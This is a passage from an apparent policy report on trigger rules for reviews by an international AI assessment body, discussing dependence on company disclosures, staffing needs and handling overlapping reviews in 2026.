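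A trigger rule also relies heavily on what companies disclose. Developers' own announcements set off nine of the 13 alarms. If a company says nothing, no alarm goes off, as with the Anthropic break-ins between April and July 2026, although Anthropic did not know about those either. A rule that responds to disclosure could even discourage companies from disclosing. Legal duties to report incidents reduce this problem, and Pouget and colleagues mention proposals to protect companies that share accurate information. Assessors can also show which evidence comes from companies. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every source that an AI company published, or of which at least half the authors work for one. They could mark a judgment in the same way if it would not stand without company evidence.

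Staffing is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose a review takes four people half their time for ten weeks, or 20 weeks of full-time work. Six reviews over 80 weeks would then need one and a half full-time staff, and a separate review for each of the 13 alarms would need more than three. These are small numbers for a body with permanent staff, but the UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Pouget and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the UN could match the expertise of Britain's AI institute.

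The work also comes in bursts. In August 2026 the body would have been reviewing agents and hacking ability at the same time, and would probably have needed some of the same experts for both. It could keep a list of specialists who have already declared their interests and agreed to be available at short notice. If it still couldn't staff both reviews, it could post the two-week notices on time and set a later date for one of the briefs.
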